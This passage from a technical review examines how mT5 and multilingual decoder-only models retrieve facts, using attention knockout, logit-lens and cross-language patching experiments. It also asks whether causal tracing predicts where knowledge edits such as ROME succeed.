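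The timing is approximate. When four layers are blocked, the other 20 can still attend to the same tokens, so a small effect in an early window doesn't show that those layers don't use the subject. The encoder also mixes information between positions, so blocking the other words may remove some information about the subject. Geva and colleagues warn of a related problem in GPT, where information may already have moved between two positions before the blocked layers.

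The encoder could also have worked out the answer at the marker for the missing word, leaving the decoder only to copy it. Fierro and colleagues blocked the marker's attention to other source tokens in the encoder and found that little information flowed to it from them, which counts against this possibility.

They also report that the last token of mT5 holds critical information that flows between layers through cross-attention. This finding is harder to interpret because cross-attention reads only encoder positions, so the blocked connection was probably in the decoder's self-attention. They suggest that the last token records which blank the model is filling, because blocking attention to the decoder's marker gave almost the same curve. But when the prefix has no article, the marker is the last token, so the two tests are identical and the similarity is not separate evidence.

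### Cross-attention supplies the answer

Fierro and colleagues then used Geva's extraction test, which applies the logit lens to a sublayer's output and checks whether the top token is the final answer. In mT5, most matches came from cross-attention, with peaks at decoder layers 19 and 22, while MLPs played a secondary role.

MLPs were much more prominent in XGLM and EuroLLM, the two multilingual decoder-only models. On this measure, mT5 is closer to English GPT-2 XL than those two models are, so the number of stacks can't explain all the differences between models. mT5 also differs from the T5 retrieval models, in which cross-attention mainly passed on words related to the query and late MLPs identified the document. The retrieval models had to produce new document tokens, whereas mT5's answers are ordinary words.

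The extraction test shows where the answer becomes visible but doesn't establish where the model retrieved it. The encoder state at "France" might already contain "Paris" in a form a cross-attention head can copy. Alternatively, the state might represent France in general, and the head's value and output matrices might convert this into "Paris".

Geva and colleagues found evidence of such conversion in GPT-2 XL. When an attention output had the answer as its top token, the answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000. In 30.2% of these cases, the weights of at least one head linked the subject to the answer. Fierro and colleagues report no similar analysis of mT5, and they did not test the first step of Geva's account, in which MLPs add attributes to the subject. Geva's measure applies the output matrix to the subject's states, which would be unreliable for encoder states.

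### Moving a decoder state between languages

Fierro and colleagues patched the decoder's last-token state between prompts to find out when the decoder has the relation, the language and the answer. In one example, the donor prompt is "France's capital is" and the recipient prompt is "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). They copied the donor's state into the same decoder layer of the recipient run, where the remaining layers still read the encoder output for the Spanish sentence about Germany.

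| Answer after the patch | What it suggests about the donor's state |
|---|---|
| Berlín | It has not imposed its language or its answer. |
| Berlin | It contains the instruction to answer in English, but not yet the answer. |
| París | It contains the answer, but not yet the language. |
| Paris | It contains the finished English answer. |

The researchers counted only answers whose spelling differed between the two languages. In mT5, patches produced the equivalent of "Berlin" for 20% to 38% of pairs, depending on the recipient language, and the equivalent of "París" for no more than 1.1%. The decoder therefore seems to receive the output language before it has the answer, rather than computing a language-neutral answer and then translating it.

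In this example, both prompts ask for a capital, so the patch can't show when the relation arrives. Fierro and colleagues therefore also paired prompts about the same subject but with different relations. The donor might again be "France's capital is", while the recipient is "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). If the answer changes to "París", the patch has transferred the relation but not the language, and if it changes to "French", the reverse is true. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each result.

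| Recipient language | Relation only, EuroLLM | Relation only, mT5 | Language only, EuroLLM | Language only, mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.7 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Russian | 61.7 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Korean | 71.4 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 12.1 |
| Arabic | 52.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 7.5 |

EuroLLM often transferred the relation without the language, and XGLM usually did too, which indicates that the relation reaches the last token first in these models. mT5 rarely did this. In mT5, patching between English prompts showed the relation in the last token at layers 15 to 21, and patching between languages showed the output language arriving at around layers 15 to 19. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the two arrive at about the same time.

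The mT5 figures are weak evidence for the opposite order. Across all ten recipient languages, 190 of 1,669 usable pairs (11.4%) gave the language-only answer, compared with 43 of 1,683 (2.6%) for the relation-only answer. But the language may not have arrived first, because later decoder layers can still read "idioma oficial" from the encoder output after the patch and restore the original relation.

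Every donor prompt was also in English. If mT5 tends to produce English when its activations are disturbed, the result would look the same as a transfer of language. Using French donors with Spanish recipients would help distinguish the two explanations, since only a transfer should produce French answers.

### Why the relation and language may arrive together

Fierro and colleagues' explanation is that mT5's decoder doesn't need to read in stages because the encoder output stays the same. They can't tell whether mT5 represents the relation and the language separately, and they leave it to future work to study more closely what the decoder attends to as each arrives.

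Their explanation accounts for the lack of a fixed order better than for the timing. The decoder can access the full encoder output from its first layer, yet the patches start to transfer the relation and language only around layer 15. Something else must delay the decoder's use of this information, perhaps because it first has to form suitable queries. The early peak in the knockout experiment suggests that the decoder reads some of the source well before layer 15.

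The decoder may also have reason to read the encoder output in stages even though that output is constant. In Tang and colleagues' small encoder-decoder, a head in the first decoder layer had to read a position from the source before a head in the second could find the right colour. mT5 might similarly need to read the relation before it can select what to extract from the subject.

The encoder may instead have already combined the information. In GPT, the state at "France" in "France's capital is" can't reflect the word "capital", which comes later. In mT5's encoder, it can reflect both that word and the language of the sentence. The decoder could then get the relation and language from a single encoder state. If so, the cause is the encoder's bidirectional attention rather than the decoder's repeated access to the same output.

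Patching the encoder output could test this possibility. The experimenter would use "France's capital is" as the recipient and "France's language is" as the donor, and patch only the rows for "France". If the answer changed from "Paris" to "French", those rows must contain the relation. If it changed only when the experimenter patched the row for "language", the relation must have stayed largely separate from the subject.

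To test Fierro's explanation directly, researchers could train two encoder-decoders that differ only in what the decoder reads. In one, every decoder layer would read the encoder's final output, as usual. In the other, each decoder layer would read the encoder layer at the same depth. If only the second model received the relation before the language, access to a constant encoder output would probably explain why mT5 doesn't.

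### Tracing a fact and editing it

Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers editing facts in multilingual models should consider both early and late MLPs. They base this on where they found causal effects, and did not edit any facts. Evidence from GPT models gives reason to doubt that such effects show where to edit.

Meng and colleagues chose their edit location by causal tracing. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory and adds a small change $\Delta$ so that

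$$(W+\Delta)k = v^*.$$

Here $k$ is the MLP's internal vector at the subject's last token, and $v^*$ is an output that makes the model give the new answer. These edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the MLPs at the early site store facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact worked better at the layers where tracing had located it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual edit location, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

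ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues then tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, and there the choice of layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even when the task closely matched the tracing experiment. They conclude that the layers carrying a fact need not be the best ones to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites later work on more models that reached the same conclusion.

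### Unstable and distributed locations

Tracing can also give different locations for the same fact. In GPT-2 XL, *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced the knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, and the results fell in the same broad region, so they give more reason to distrust any single layer as the location than to reject the early site.

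Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied 2,000 facts in each of two decoder-only models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They passed the subject's state through selected layers and gave the skipped layers activations from another subject. They then looked for a set of layers that still produced the right answer but no longer did when they removed any one of them.

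These sets usually contained several layers, and 33% of those in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of the facts in each model, Hochman and colleagues found another set that worked. In Llama, the original sets ended at layer 4.6 on average, and the alternatives at layer 13.9. They suggest that an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step in the computation, even if the fact isn't stored there. They don't know whether the models use the alternative sets in normal operation.

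Some evidence is more favourable to tracing. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing masked diffusion models overlapped with the early site, though not exactly, but they chose their edit layers by measuring editing success directly. Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* that tracing is a useful guide for editing Qwen2-Audio. They traced spoken facts mainly to the middle and late layers of the audio encoder, and edits there changed the model's answers.

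Their comparison is a weak test of that conclusion because it covers only the three highest-ranked layers for each type of edit and none with low tracing effects. Even among those three, higher-ranked layers didn't always score higher. When they edited the language model at the last subject word, the third-ranked layer scored 63.9 and the first-ranked layer 56.5. A successful edit in the audio encoder also doesn't show that the encoder stores the fact, since the edit could change how the language model interprets the spoken name.

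### What to test in encoder-decoders

Hase, Benz and Hochman used only decoder-only models. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether tracing in an encoder-decoder predicts edit success for individual facts, or whether the traced location stays the same when the wording changes.

Researchers have edited encoder-decoders without using tracing to choose the layers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) includes edits to T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters and finds that changing MLPs worked better than changing attention. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), the gradient-based methods change the last two layers of both stacks for every fact.

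The closest comparison is the T5 retrieval model that Zhang and colleagues edited. Patching led them to MLPs in the middle and final decoder layers, but the editing results described earlier show that it did not identify the best layers within that range. The comparison used average effects, so it doesn't show whether patching could be used to choose a layer for an individual document.

In mT5, tracing would give little guidance on which encoder layer to edit, because the early site spans all of them. ROME can take $k$ from the last subject token in the encoder, as in GPT, but it would need adapting for the decoder, which has no subject token. There, $k$ would have to come from the position that predicts the answer. By the later layers, that position also contains the relation and the output language, so an edit there might change the answer in English but not in Spanish.

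Fierro's data includes several wordings of each relation, and when mT5 answered more than one correctly, the researchers picked one at random. Tracing all the correct wordings would show whether the same layer and subject token have the strongest effect across wordings. Editing the same facts at each encoder layer would then show whether tracing predicts edit success any better in mT5 than in GPT-J.
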